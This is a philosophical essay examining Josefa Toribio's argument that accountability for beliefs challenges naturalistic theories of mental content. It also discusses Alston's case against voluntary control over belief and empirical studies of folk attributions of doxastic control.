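# Accountability for beliefs as a challenge to naturalistic theories of meaning and mind

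## Belief, content and accountability

The *content* of a belief is the way it represents the world as being. The belief that the last train leaves at 11.40 is about a train, and it is true if that train leaves at 11.40 and false if it doesn't. Since the late 1970s many philosophers have tried to explain content in terms the natural sciences could accept, such as causes, correlations and evolutionary history. But people also hold one another accountable for their beliefs. They ask for reasons, and they criticise a person who should have checked. Nobody treats a dog or an infant that way. The philosopher Josefa Toribio (2002) argued in *Semantic Responsibility* that theories based on evolutionary history can explain how a creature gets something wrong but not how a believer comes to be at fault for it.

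### Content and the possibility of error

The need to explain content is easiest to see with sentences. A written sentence is ink on a page, yet it can be true or false. As Shea (2013) points out in *Naturalising Representational Content*, thoughts can be true or false too, and they can concern things that are far away, long past, merely possible or wholly imaginary. Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who drew attention to this directedness, thought that only minds had it. If thinking is a physical process in or around a person's brain, something has to make that process a thought about a train, for example, and it is not obvious what.

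Written signs get their meaning partly by agreement. For example, "%" means percent because people use it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that thoughts do not seem to get their content this way, since a person can think about percentages before anyone has settled on a sign for them. That is why most of these theories explain mental content first and language later.

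A theory of content must explain why a brain state represents anything at all, when most physical states (the temperature of a stone, say) presumably do not. It must also explain why the state represents one thing rather than another. Whether a belief is true is a separate question. The belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny, but only because that is its content. If its content were instead that today is hot, it would be false on a cold day, even a sunny one.

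Naturalistic theories of meaning have difficulty explaining error. In one sense of "means", smoke means fire and certain spots mean measles. Meaning of this kind cannot be false, because if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The sentence "Colleen has measles", however, means that Colleen has measles whether or not she has them. Beliefs also keep their content when they are false, so a theory that gives them only the kind of meaning smoke has is not yet a theory of belief. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan quotes a passage in which Fred Dretske, who did as much as anyone to develop these theories, says that a system has something approximating meaning only if it can misrepresent.

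The crudest causal theory of mental content leaves no room for error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes it in order to reject it. It holds that a mental state represents the presence of a cat if and only if the presence of a cat is always what causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. We would like to say that her belief is about a cat and is false. But a fox has just caused a state of this type, so according to the theory the state cannot represent that a cat is present. The best candidate for its content is now "a cat or a small fox", and since a small fox is there, Joan's belief is true. Anything else she mistook for a cat would also become part of the content, so that belief would be true as well.

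Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content. Much of the literature consists of attempts to solve it. In *Situated Neural Representations* (2022), Gualtiero Piccinini gives the similar example of someone who mistakes a horse for a cow in poor visibility, and reports that there is no consensus on how a naturalistic theory can allow for such errors.

### What makes a theory naturalistic

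"Naturalistic" is used in many ways, so it helps to keep to one definition. On Shea's fairly strict definition, a naturalistic theory of content must provide illuminating explanatory connections between content and properties that are non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative. It must also be compatible with the view that content supervenes on the physical, meaning that there can be no difference in content without some physical difference somewhere.

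The semantic exclusion rules out explaining what a thought means by citing what it is about, because that uses one semantic property to explain another. The mental exclusion rules out Paul Grice's account of linguistic meaning. Grice held, roughly, that a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to have some effect on an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. This may be a good account of what speakers do, but intentions have contents of their own, and Grice did not explain where those come from. The normative exclusion, which matters most for accountability, rules out explaining why a thought is about horses by observing that people *ought* to have it only when horses are present.

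The definition does not require reduction. Biology and psychology study many properties that nobody can translate into basic physics, but on Shea's view these sciences are still naturalistic because their properties have substantive explanatory connections, which can have exceptions, to those of other sciences. A critic therefore has to show that no illuminating connection is available. Pointing out that "she should have checked" means something different from any sentence about causes or natural selection is not enough, since a naturalistic theorist can agree. The theorist has to supply a connection, and cannot do so by repeating that people are physical things and so whatever is true of them must be natural somehow. Shea also acknowledges that the definition follows a stringent usage and that some philosophers would count other accounts of the mind as naturalistic. A theory that fails by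 this standard need not be committed to anything supernatural.

A *norm* is a standard for what people ought or ought not to do or believe, or for how things ought to be. Elizabeth Anscombe's example of two shopping lists, which Toribio (2008) borrows in *Normativity*, shows how norms differ from descriptions. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical, but only the man's list sets a standard for what he should do. If his list includes butter and he takes margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and rewriting the list would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man took margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and the detective can correct it by changing the word.

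Many naturalistic theorists resist the argument that truth is already a norm because a false belief is one that has gone wrong. Shea (2024), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, considers a honeybee's dance that represents nectar 250 metres away in the direction of the sun. The dance is correct if there is nectar there and incorrect otherwise. Shea takes this difference to be descriptive and to imply nothing about what any bee ought to do. Theorists who appeal to biological function usually say the same about malfunction. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, and in that sense it is failing, but no "ought" follows without a further premise.

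Shea's claim, however, applies only to signals between animals and to what psychologists call subpersonal states, such as the states of a visual system that a person is never aware of and never reasons with. Shea does not extend it to the states people have to answer for, which are personal-level states such as beliefs. These are available to consciousness and can serve as the whole person's reasons for thinking or doing something.

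The theories at issue fall into three main families. Causal theories hold that a state is about whatever causes it in the right way, so thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The main task for these theories is to specify "the right way", because a blow to the head or a fox seen at an odd angle might also cause a thought of a dog. Informational theories hold that a state is about what it carries information about, meaning what its occurrence makes certain or more probable. For instance, faster firing in certain cells of the visual cortex raises the probability that there is a horizontal line in view. Teleological theories make content depend on what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, selected a state or its mechanism to do. On one such theory, a bee's dance represents nectar at a particular place because flying where dances of that pattern pointed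 helped earlier hives survive when there was nectar there.

The families of theories overlap. Dretske, for example, began with information and later added function, proposing that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. None of the families has won general acceptance. Shea, surveying the field in 2013, found serious problems with each as a complete theory and suggested that different kinds of system may need different theories. Shea recommends starting with simple subpersonal cases and working up. This is reasonable, but it means that a theory's success with bees and visual cells is at best indirect evidence about the beliefs of a person who can give reasons.

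### Being wrong and having to answer for it

If the last train in the earlier example in fact leaves at 11.15, a friend can look at the departure board and find that the belief is false. The friend can also ask whether the belief came from a reliable source, one that usually gives the right time. The friend could assess both the belief and how it came about without speaking to the believer.

The friend might also ask the believer, "Why did you think it was 11.40?" If the believer answers that an old timetable was lying in a drawer, the friend may well reply, "You should have checked," which is a criticism of the believer. Someone is *accountable* for a belief when others can properly ask them to justify it and can properly criticise them for failing to do so. The word "properly" makes accountability a normative status, since people can demand reasons from someone without being right to.

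Accountability for a belief does not depend on whether the belief is true. If the old timetable had happened to be right, the passenger would have caught the train but would still have been careless. If the railway's own departure board had shown the wrong time, the passenger who relied on it would have had a false belief, but it would be harsh to blame them. In both cases the passenger is the sort of believer who can be asked for reasons, but the reasons are better in the second.

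It makes no sense to ask some believers for their reasons. A dog might sit under a tree because there is a squirrel in it, and stay there after the squirrel has gone. The dog is then mistaken. One could even rate the reliability of its methods, since a dog's eyes and nose are presumably a good guide to squirrels over short periods. But it is odd to ask whether the dog was *entitled* to believe the squirrel was still there, or whether it should have looked again before settling down to wait.

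Toribio describes a trained logician, Joe, who asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. He knows that London is larger than Paris, and he has just learnt from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis. Joe and the dog are both wrong about the world, but Joe can be asked for his reasons, and if he set them out, he could see for himself that they imply the opposite. He should have done better, and that hardly depends on whether he ever visits either city or loses anything by his mistake.

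Scolding a dog does not hold it accountable for a belief, because scolding may change what the dog does next time but is not a request for its grounds. A more serious problem for the example is that the question about the dog could seem odd for several reasons. Perhaps the dog cannot be accountable because it has no language in which to reply, because it cannot consider whether its evidence is any good, or because it belongs to no community whose members demand reasons of one another. The example does not show which of these explanations is right, and a naturalistic theory would have to account for something quite different in each case.

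The example does show that explaining error and explaining accountability are separate tasks. The dog's mistake is a case of misrepresentation. A theory that explained the squirrel case, and Joan's fox case as well, would solve the problem that has occupied most of the literature, but it might still fail to explain why Joe is accountable and the dog is not.

### What a reader has to check

Whether this is a real difficulty for naturalistic theories depends on four questions, and a wrong answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

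People may not be accountable for their beliefs at all, because they do not decide what to believe in the way they decide to raise an arm. Someone who looks out at the rain cannot help believing that it is raining. If criticism were fair only where there was a choice, much ordinary criticism of beliefs would be unfair. A theory of content could then hardly be faulted for failing to explain accountability for beliefs, since nobody would have it. The theory would only need to explain why people talk as if they were accountable.

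Toribio holds that accountability requires a capacity for reflective evaluation, the ability to assess one's own belief, or one's reasons for it, as good or bad. If something less demanding is enough, such as giving up a belief when contrary evidence turns up, then some animals may come close to being accountable, and a naturalistic theory has less to explain than it seemed.

Accountability may not be part of what a belief is. A dog can seem to believe that there is a squirrel in a tree, but it is not accountable for believing it. If this description is right, accountability does not belong to belief as such, and a theory of content could be complete without mentioning it. Some other theory, of persons or of social life, might explain accountability instead. To count against a theory of content, the challenge would have to establish a closer tie, for instance by showing that some human beliefs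 could not have the contents they have unless the people who hold them were accountable for them.

Naturalistic theories of meaning variously appeal to causes, correlations and histories of selection, so one family's failure to explain accountability need not carry over to the others. All of them must meet the standard in Shea's definition, which is to give an illuminating connection without assuming an "ought" in the premises. They also have two things to explain. The first is that adults can reflect on their reasons, a psychological fact that a naturalistic theory has some hope of accounting for. The second is that adults *ought* to answer for what they believe. This is a norm, and a complete account of how people come to be able to reflect could still leave it unexplained.

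## The argument from accountability, step by step

Toribio starts by defining responsibility for a belief. She then works through cases, using the definition to sort beliefs into kinds, and asks which kinds a naturalistic theory can explain. Most of the controversial steps are in the sorting.

### Semantic responsibility

In *Semantic Responsibility*, Toribio calls a person *semantically responsible* for a belief if and only if two conditions hold:

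- the person is a properly functioning cognitive system;
- others could reasonably have expected the person to fulfil their intellectual obligations.

When both conditions hold, it is appropriate to praise or blame the person for the belief. People fulfil their intellectual obligations by appreciating what a belief commits them to and being ready to give and consider reasons for and against it. For example, a passenger who believes that the last train leaves at 11.40 is committed to its not having left by 11.30, and has to be ready to look at a newer timetable if a friend produces one.

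The condition about obligations concerns what others could have expected of the believer, not what the believer did. Someone who neglects their obligations entirely is therefore still semantically responsible, which is why others can blame them. Toribio takes an example from the epistemologist William Alston, who imagines accepting a colleague's opinion of a job candidate without asking whether the colleague, Broom, is a good judge of candidates. Broom is an excellent judge, but all the evidence Alston would have found by asking around misleadingly suggests otherwise. By not checking, Alston ends up with a true belief that he would otherwise have rejected. Alston thinks he is justified in holding it. Toribio sets the question of justification aside and holds that he is semantically responsible either way. He should have checked, and he was merely lucky to be right.

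The example also shows why she calls this responsibility semantic and not epistemic. It bears on what sort of belief someone has, whereas epistemic responsibility bears on whether the belief is justified. A badly supported belief can be of the same sort as a well supported one.

Toribio contrasts her view with that of Robert Brandom, who explains content through the inferences that speakers commit themselves to. She stays neutral on whether the obligations derive from words, from concepts or from neither, so lack of speech is not supposed to be what excuses the dog under the tree. But her definition requires readiness to take part in giving reasons, and it is hard to see how a creature without any language could do that. Language may therefore be necessary in practice even if it is not the source of the obligations.

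### Pathological, mindless and mindful beliefs

A belief is *pathological* if it results from a physical malfunction in the believer. It is *mindless* if the believer is functioning properly but nobody could reasonably have expected them to fulfil any intellectual obligations regarding it. It is *mindful* if the believer is functioning properly and could reasonably have been expected to fulfil such obligations. Toribio does not use "mindless" as an insult, and thinks that most perceptual beliefs are mindless and that most beliefs are perceptual. On this view, people are not semantically responsible for most of what they believe, and only a minority of beliefs are supposed to trouble naturalistic theories.

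Her example of a pathological belief is a person with senile dementia's false belief that a neighbour's dog is dangerous. It would be a mistake to blame this person for the belief, because she is not functioning properly. In *Normativity*, Toribio draws a parallel with the insanity defence in criminal law. Mrs Griffiths, who is 85 and has dementia, suffocates her sleeping granddaughter, whom she mistakes for a wild animal. A court does not hold her responsible. Toribio compares people in this position to a faulty gas heater that kills someone by giving off carbon monoxide.

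To illustrate mindless belief, she asks you to imagine walking out of the front door and seeing three steps. There are actually four, and you fall on the last one. Your eyes and brain are working normally, but an illusion has misled you. You have misrepresented the world, and no one could reasonably have expected you to avoid the mistake.

The legal counterpart is a case from Sudan. Ngok Keir heard noises in a field of durra, a kind of sorghum, and threw his fish spear at what he thought was a marauding monkey. He killed a woman who was cutting the crop. The court found him not guilty because monkeys did frequent the field and spearing them was legal. Toribio treats this as an excusable mistake by someone whose mind was working properly. It is a less clear example than the steps, because Keir had drawn an inference, and one could reasonably say that he should have looked before throwing.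 To reject that criticism, the court had to judge how much care it was reasonable to expect of him. Facts about his hearing and the habits of monkeys were relevant to that judgment but did not constitute it.

The belief of Alston's student of Locke could be either pathological or mindless. The student believes that Locke held everything to be a matter of opinion. He should believe that Locke restricted a person's knowledge to their own ideas. As Alston describes him, he lacks the ability to follow abstract philosophical reasoning, and nothing he could do would improve his understanding. Toribio takes this to be a mild cognitive disorder, so he is not responsible for his mistake. The diagnosis is questionable, since plenty of people with nothing wrong with them cannot follow Locke, and she concedes in a note that whether to call it a difference or a malfunction depends on one's social and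 political tastes. If it is only a difference, his belief is mindless rather than pathological, and he is still not to blame for it.

Now suppose that the student is capable of understanding Locke but has been lazy. If he had read the text carefully and thought about the professor's explanations, he would have got it right. Toribio says that he should have known better and that his belief is mindful. The two students might write the same wrong sentence in an exam, but they differ in what each could have done with the reasons available to him.

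### Tuneability by reasons

"He should have known better" seems to imply that he could have believed something else. Alston argues that people control too few of their beliefs for this kind of criticism to apply to belief in general. Toribio replies that the relevant ability is not a power to choose beliefs. She adapts an idea from Daniel Dennett's work on free will, that "she could have done otherwise" is about the future as much as the past. It means that a properly functioning agent can learn from how things turned out and act differently in a similar situation.

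Toribio adds that the learning has to work through reasons, and she calls the resulting capacity *forward-looking tuneability by reasons*. The philosopher Matthias Steup had suggested that even Alston's hopeless student might at least learn to give up his false belief, perhaps after a bad grade. Toribio answers that a few electric shocks might achieve that. She requires that the student be able to come to understand why the correct reading of Locke is correct. Drugs and hypnosis don't meet this requirement, although they might leave him with exactly the belief he ought to have. The process by which a species of bird comes to avoid a poisonous insect doesn't meet it either, since natural selection does not work through reasons.

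Toribio applies the test to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows about the illusion mindfully believes that the lines are equal, but one still looks longer. Toribio concludes that the person also mindlessly believes that it is longer. This is less convincing, because Gareth Evans, whose view she opposes, took perceptual experience to be a different kind of state from belief, and a lasting illusion is the kind of case that makes his view attractive. Her wording also shifts between two claims. She first says that the person cannot help believing that the lines look the way they look, which is true and consistent with believing that they are equal. She then says that the person cannot help believing that one line *is* longer. Only the second claim would give us a mindless belief that does not respond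 to reasons, and one can accept the first without it.

Tuneability is a psychological capacity, and nothing so far suggests that psychology could not explain it. The word "reasonably" in the definition looks more difficult for a naturalist.

### Critical pop-out

Nobody can examine every belief, so Toribio requires instead that a responsible believer be *able* to step back and assess a belief critically, and that they have a skill for recognising when to do so. She calls this skill *critical pop-out*, because the situation strikes the person as one that needs a second look. For example, a passenger glancing at an old timetable may notice the year printed at the top without looking for it, and only then start to wonder about the train.

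Toribio argues, very briefly, that this skill cannot itself depend on reasoning, because that would start an infinite regress. To fill in her argument, suppose that the passenger could check her belief about the train only after judging, for some reason, that it needed checking. That judgment would be another belief, and she might have formed it carelessly. To form it responsibly, she would first have to judge, for some further reason, that the question of whether to check was worth considering. The same would be true of that judgment, and of the one before it, so she would never get to check the timetable. Something must therefore trigger critical reflection without being a product of it.

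Toribio assigns this job to subpersonal processes, and the reflection that follows to the person. She keeps the idea in later work, arguing in *Featured Philosop-her* (Toribio 2015) that judging is a mental action but not a voluntary one, partly because it draws on this skill, whose workings are often opaque to the person who has it.

The regress shows only that some noticing has to happen without reasoning at the time, so reasons may still influence the skill. A medical student who learns why a certain symptom is misleading may later notice it immediately, and she can explain why she should. Toribio allows for this when she describes the underlying processes as well trained.

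Critical pop-out also explains Toribio's claim that the person who fell on the steps is not semantically responsible at all. The claim is puzzling because she seems to have done everything anyone could reasonably expect, which on a natural reading makes her a responsible believer who happened to be wrong. But nothing about the steps struck her as needing a second look, so she had no opportunity to exercise her critical abilities.

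This answer may excuse too many people, since presumably nothing struck the lazy student as needing a second look either. Toribio has to reply that he could have noticed, and she does say that mindfulness depends on what a person is disposed to do. A belief is already mindful if the person could, under some circumstances and *without further learning*, bring it to mind and examine it. Her example is an expert chess player who has never noticed that she tends to bring her queen out early, but who would notice and examine this tendency if she started losing. The player's belief that she should bring the queen out early is mindful although she has never consciously considered it. A fully conscious belief can still be mindless if its holder is in no way disposed to question it.

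Elsewhere, Toribio uses a different test. She says that a perceptual belief is mindful if others could reasonably expect the person to *become* a better perceiver, and she includes people who never seem to see that the rubbish bag is full. She also says that one can and should learn to look for signs of boredom in one's students' faces. A lecturer who has never learnt this might believe that a bored class is enjoying itself. The lecturer could not notice the mistake without further learning, so the belief is mindless by the chess player's test. But it is mindful by the other test, because it is reasonable to expect a lecturer to have learnt to spot boredom.

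People often apply the second of these tests in everyday criticism, as when they say "you ought to have learnt that by now". The choice of test matters to a naturalist because a causal theory might describe a person's ability to notice something without further learning, whereas what others may reasonably expect that person to learn is a normative matter from the start.

### The isolated community

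Another of Alston's examples raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. An isolated community has no evidence except its own rigid traditions, and its members come to believe many falsehoods. Toribio points out that the verdict on them depends on how one understands "could" in "could reasonably have been expected".

In the restricted sense, what people could do depends on their actual social, historical and material circumstances. If nothing in the community's surroundings would help anyone become critical of tradition, it is unreasonable to expect the members to criticize it. Their beliefs are then mindless, much like the belief about the steps, except that their social environment has misled them. In the unrestricted sense, every human being should meet a certain standard of inquiry, whatever their circumstances. Because better methods exist and the members did not use them, their beliefs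 are mindful and they are to blame for their errors.

Toribio does not choose between the two senses. She thinks that people switch between them when they discuss such cases, and that there is no way to establish which is correct. She considers it a virtue of her account that it preserves this ambiguity.

This may be the best evidence in either paper that causal and functional facts do not determine who is at fault. Every such fact about the community can stay the same, including its history, its members' brains and the evidence they have, while the verdict changes with the standard one applies. But the example also creates a problem for her, because if there is no settled answer to whether a belief is mindful, "mindful" begins to look more like a verdict other people reach about a believer than a state the believer is in. The unrestricted sense is also hard to combine with critical pop-out,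 which she says every responsible believer must possess. A villager might quickly notice signs of thin ice or a dishonest trader but lack this skill with the community's doctrines.

### The argument in numbered premises

Toribio does not number the steps of her argument. Set out in order, they are:

1. Accountability requires a capacity for reflective evaluation.
2. People are accountable for some of their beliefs, and this makes those beliefs a distinct kind of state.
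3. Causal, informational and functional facts settle what a state indicates or what it is for, and whether a mechanism worked.
4. Those facts do not settle whether an error was culpable.

Therefore, theories confined to those facts leave a kind of belief unexplained.

Premise 1 rests on Toribio's claim that only someone who can understand and respond to reasons, and who has the skill of critical pop-out, can be a responsible believer. This requires more than giving up a belief when contrary evidence turns up, because the believer must also be able to step back and appraise the belief. None of her cases involves a believer who responds to reasons but cannot reflect on them, so the cases do not show that responsible belief requires the ability to reflect.

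The conclusion does not depend on premise 1, since it follows from premises 2 to 4 whatever accountability requires. Premise 1 is useful because it shows what a naturalist has to explain. If accountability depends partly on reflection, then a theory that explained reflection would explain part of accountability.

Premise 2 contains two claims, and the second is more ambitious. Toribio supports it by arguing that beliefs open to self-criticism play such a different role in a person's thinking from other beliefs that it is "fruitful" to regard the two as different cognitive kinds. But a classification can be fruitful without marking a sharp boundary, and Toribio has herself objected to sharp boundaries in this area. Keith Frankish's book *Mind and Supermind* divides belief into a non-conscious kind that comes in degrees and a conscious kind that is all or nothing. In a 2007 review, Toribio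 agreed that belief is not a single kind of thing, but doubted whether all conscious beliefs are all or nothing and whether all non-conscious ones come in degrees. She thought that such a sharp division would invite counterexamples. Her own division falls in a different place, but the lecturer and the isolated community pose a similar problem for it.

Premise 3 is a concession to the naturalist. John Haugeland had argued, using the example of birds that avoid yellow butterflies, that biological theories cannot distinguish a malfunction from a mistake made by a system in good working order. Toribio thinks that they can, and that they can account for a mistake like the one about the steps. She directs her objection about blame only at teleological theories, so premises 3 and 4 extend her argument by including causal and informational facts. The extension is natural because a cause or a correlation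 creates no reasonable expectations. She also notes that purely causal theories already face the disjunction problem.

Premise 4 is plausible only on a modest reading of "settle". If two lazy students were alike in every physical respect, with identical histories and surroundings, it would be very strange for one to be at fault and the other not. So the physical facts taken together may well fix who is culpable, and nothing in Toribio's cases suggests otherwise. Some causal facts are also plainly relevant, since the lazy student and the incapable one differ in what they are able to do. The premise can still claim that the particular facts these theories use, about what a state indicates or what it is for, do not explain why the lazy student is at fault and the incapable one is not.

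Premises 3 and 4 together show that these theories do not explain culpability. The further conclusion that they leave a *kind of belief* unexplained requires the ambitious half of premise 2. But accountability may be a status like being married, which changes a person's legal position without making them a different kind of human being for biologists to explain.

### A weak and a strong conclusion

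Toribio's text supports only the weak conclusion that theories confined to causal, informational and functional facts are incomplete. In places, though, she seems to be aiming for the stronger conclusion that no naturalistic theory could ever explain culpable error.

*Semantic Responsibility* is the more cautious of Toribio's two papers. In it, she says that teleological theories have real but limited value and fall short on culpable misrepresentation. She calls mindful beliefs the "very hardest case" for a thoroughly naturalistic treatment, which leaves open the possibility that such a treatment could succeed.

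In *Normativity*, Toribio goes further, writing that teleological theories "do not —and cannot—" account for culpable error. Her argument draws on Charles Taylor. Suppose two people have quarrelled and one says "I'm sorry". In one sense these were the right words because they reconciled the two people, but they could do that only because of what they mean. A loud explosion might also have ended the quarrel by frightening both people into forgetting it. From a cold-blooded point of view, setting one off might have been the right move, but the explosion would still have meant nothing. Taylor concludes that, where meaning is concerned, being right is not reducible to success in some task outside language. Toribio adds that teleological theories define right and wrong representation by just that sort of success, such as avoiding poison, and so must miss what is distinctive of meaning.

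Even if this is correct, it excludes only theories that reduce rightness to success in a task. Other non-normative facts might still explain rightness. Taylor's point also does not establish accountability. Toribio observes that the logician Joe's belief about St. Louis would be false even if he never had any dealings with the city. The same is true of the belief about the steps. Someone who miscounts them from a window and then stays indoors has a false belief, although nothing goes wrong as a result. Yet Toribio's classification makes that belief mindless. So the fact that an error does not consist in a practical failure cannot be what makes it culpable, and an argument from that fact is about truth, not blame.

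The title of *Normativity: the Hard Problem* alludes to David Chalmers, who holds that no account of the brain's functions could explain conscious experience. Toribio says in a note that the normativity of meaning "looks equally irreducible and basic". Yet she defines the hard problem as the task of explaining culpable error within naturalistic constraints, without confusing it with malfunction or mindless misrepresentation. At the end of the paper she suggests that the prospects for naturalising normativity may depend on those for naturalising responsibility, and that only the future will tell whether this is good news. She evidently does not believe she has proved the task impossible.

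The difference in tone between the papers does not reflect a change of mind over the years. *Normativity* is often dated to 2008, but that was a reprint, according to Toribio's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). She gave a talk with the same title in 1999 and first published the paper in 2001, a year before *Semantic Responsibility*.

Her later work does not provide a shorter argument for the strong conclusion either. Some philosophers hold that a norm of correctness is part of what it is to be a belief, and so that every belief brings an "ought" with it. In *Is There an 'Ought' in Belief?*, Toribio (2013) argues that a leading argument for this view fails. She defends a rival view, on which a believer aims to accept something only if it is true. This view is called teleological, like the theories she had criticised a decade earlier, but it concerns the aims of believers, not the evolutionary functions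 of their brains, so she was not endorsing those theories.

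## Accountability for beliefs that are not chosen

Toribio's argument assumes that people are accountable for some of their beliefs. William Alston gave an influential reason to doubt this in 1988, arguing that people have too little control over what they believe for duty and blame to apply to belief in general. Toribio takes her examples of the student of Locke and the isolated community from Alston.

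### Alston's argument

Alston was arguing against the theory that a belief is justified when the person who holds it has met their intellectual duties. Duties seem to require control, since it is pointless to tell people they ought to do what they cannot. So Alston asked what kinds of control people have over their beliefs. Harvard University's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a seminar handout on his article, illustrates three kinds. People have *basic* control over raising an arm, which they simply do. They have *immediate* control over opening a door, which they do right away but by doing something else, such as turning a handle. They have *long-range* control over their weight, which they change through repeated effort over a long period.

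*Indirect influence* is weaker than any of these. It includes anything people do that affects their beliefs without their aiming at a particular belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) ("doxastic" means "about belief"). For example, someone who starts spending time with relatives whose politics differ from their own may unintentionally come to share some of their views.

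Toribio reconstructs Alston's argument in four premises:

1. A person is justified in a belief only if they have fulfilled their intellectual responsibilities regarding it.
2. They can fulfil those responsibilities only if the belief is under their voluntary control, direct or indirect.
3. Nobody has direct voluntary control over any belief.
4. Nobody has indirect voluntary control over most of their beliefs.

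So people are not justified, in this sense, in most of what they believe. Toribio points out that this is an objection to the theory only if people *are* justified in most of what they believe, which Alston assumes but does not state. She suspects he assumes it because he sympathizes with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most beliefs are perceptual and perception is usually reliable, so a reliabilist will think that most beliefs are justified. Toribio rejects the assumption and accepts the conclusion that Alston found absurd. If people have no intellectual duties regarding most of their perceptual beliefs, it is not surprising that fulfilling duties does not justify those beliefs.

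Even if Alston's argument is sound, people may still be accountable for some beliefs. He allows that people indirectly influence their views on subjects like politics, art and philosophy, and that they can be responsible for those views. Accountability would then be uncommon, as Toribio already thinks.

However, the handout explains that Alston makes blame for such beliefs derivative. A person is to blame for the belief because they are to blame for something else, such as not checking, without which they would not have held it. If all accountability for beliefs were like this, the passenger with the old timetable would answer for not looking at the departure board just as she might for not locking her front door. Her fault would be the failure to look, which would give us no reason to think that she had a special kind of belief. This is a problem for Toribio, who needs people to be accountable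 for believing, not only for what they did or failed to do beforehand.

The handout also questions the link between duty and control. If "ought" implies "can", it seems equally plausible that people have a reason to do something only if they can do it. But if "can" means "can voluntarily", and nobody can believe voluntarily, then nobody ever has a reason to believe anything. Someone looking out at the rain plainly has a reason to believe that it is raining. Either the principle is wrong, or its "can" covers more than what people can do voluntarily.

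### Whether anyone can believe at will

Alston supported his claim that nobody controls beliefs directly by asking readers to try. He asked them to imagine being offered $500,000,000 to believe that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. He was sure that he could not do it and doubted that anyone could. People talk of deciding what to believe when the evidence is mixed, but Alston thought that they either find one side more convincing or merely decide to act as if one side were true. For example, a passenger who cannot tell whether the last train leaves at 11.15 or 11.40 may decide to arrive in time for 11.15 without believing that the train leaves then.

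Sharon Ryan objects that people are free to do many things that they cannot bring themselves to do. Driving past a mother and child, she is free to run them over, but she could not do it even for a million dollars. So the fact that she cannot believe an obvious falsehood for money does not show that her beliefs are unfree. The two cases differ, though, because Ryan does not want to run anyone over. McHugh points out in *Attitudinal Control* that a person might want very much to have the profitable belief, try hard to acquire it, and still fail. He adds that nobody can put off believing something for five minutes, or believe it only on Tuesdays.

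Voluntary belief is more plausible where the evidence is finely balanced. In *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, Blake Roeber considers people who think that their evidence allows them either to believe something or to suspend judgment, and who feel compelled to do neither. Someone walking towards a road sign cannot read it from far away but can read it easily from two feet. Somewhere in between, according to Roeber, the evidence supports believing that it says "Exit 15" and suspending judgment equally well, and the walker can choose. Even if Roeber is right, this does little to defend ordinary criticism of beliefs. The evidence available to Joe, the logician who thought that St. Louis was larger than London, strongly supported the opposite conclusion.

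In *Choosing and refusing*, Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018) asked non-philosophers to read short stories and rate how far they agreed that the characters could choose what to believe. Most participants agreed that the characters could. The researchers took this as support for the view that belief is voluntary, and as evidence against the claim that the concept of belief rules out choosing one. Cusimano and Goodwin's *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States* reports four studies in which people attributed to others at least moderate intentional control over a wide variety of mental states. The amount of control seemed to vary between emotions, desires and beliefs.

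In a later study, Cusimano and Goodwin found that participants thought other people had more voluntary control over their beliefs than they themselves had over their own. According to PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (2020), participants judging others were more likely to rely on general ideas such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything." Cusimano told PsyPost that people's feeling that they have little control is probably more accurate, but that psychologists have not fully settled the question.

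These surveys cannot show whether anyone has this ability, since the participants could be wrong about it. It is also unclear what the participants meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt found in 2023 that people call a belief "chosen" even when the believer obviously acquired it by indirect means. Someone who agrees that the passenger could have chosen to believe otherwise may mean only that the passenger could have looked at the board.

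The surveys are still relevant to the practice of blaming. If people overestimate how much control others have over their beliefs, and blame them partly for that reason, then some of this blame is unfair. That would be a reason to blame less, but it would undermine accountability altogether only if accountability required the kind of control that people overestimate.

### Accountability without choice

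One way to answer Alston is to deny that accountability requires any control. Richard Feldman compares believers with teachers and parents, who ought to do their jobs well whether or not they are able to. *In defense of doxastic blame* (Rettler 2017) replies that this justifies grading people but not blaming them. A person may be too short for a basketball team, but it would be wrong to blame them for their height. Most other replies to Alston accept that accountability requires some control but deny that this control has to be a power to choose.

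Toribio thinks that Alston has the relation between control and responsibility backwards. The moon controls the tides and a thermostat controls a room's temperature, but neither chooses anything. She argues that free choice matters only once someone is already a proper candidate for praise or blame. For example, a court decides whether a person lacked control over what she did only after she has met the conditions for being judged there. Toribio acknowledges that her view resembles that of P. F. Strawson, who explained moral responsibility through people's attitudes towards one another, such as resentment.

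Toribio's legal comparison supports less than she needs. A court may well acquit a defendant who had no control over their movements, so control can be necessary for guilt even if the court considers it second. Toribio also mentions a child abandoned on your doorstep. You are responsible for the child although you had no control over its arrival, but you are responsible for what you do next, which you can control. Toribio's own reply also relies on control. She holds that a believer could have done better if they are able to learn through reasons, which assumes that responding to reasons is the kind of control that matters.

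McHugh defends this idea by comparing beliefs with intentions. People ought to believe some things and not others, which seems to make them responsible for their beliefs. But this responsibility seems to require the kind of control people have over their actions, and they don't have that kind of control over their beliefs. McHugh replies that the control need not be of the same kind. Suppose someone offers you a prize for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not you go on to drink it. If you have no reason to drink it, you cannot form the intention just to win the prize. Yet people are responsible for their intentions. Someone who intends to betray a friend can be blamed even if the betrayal never happens.

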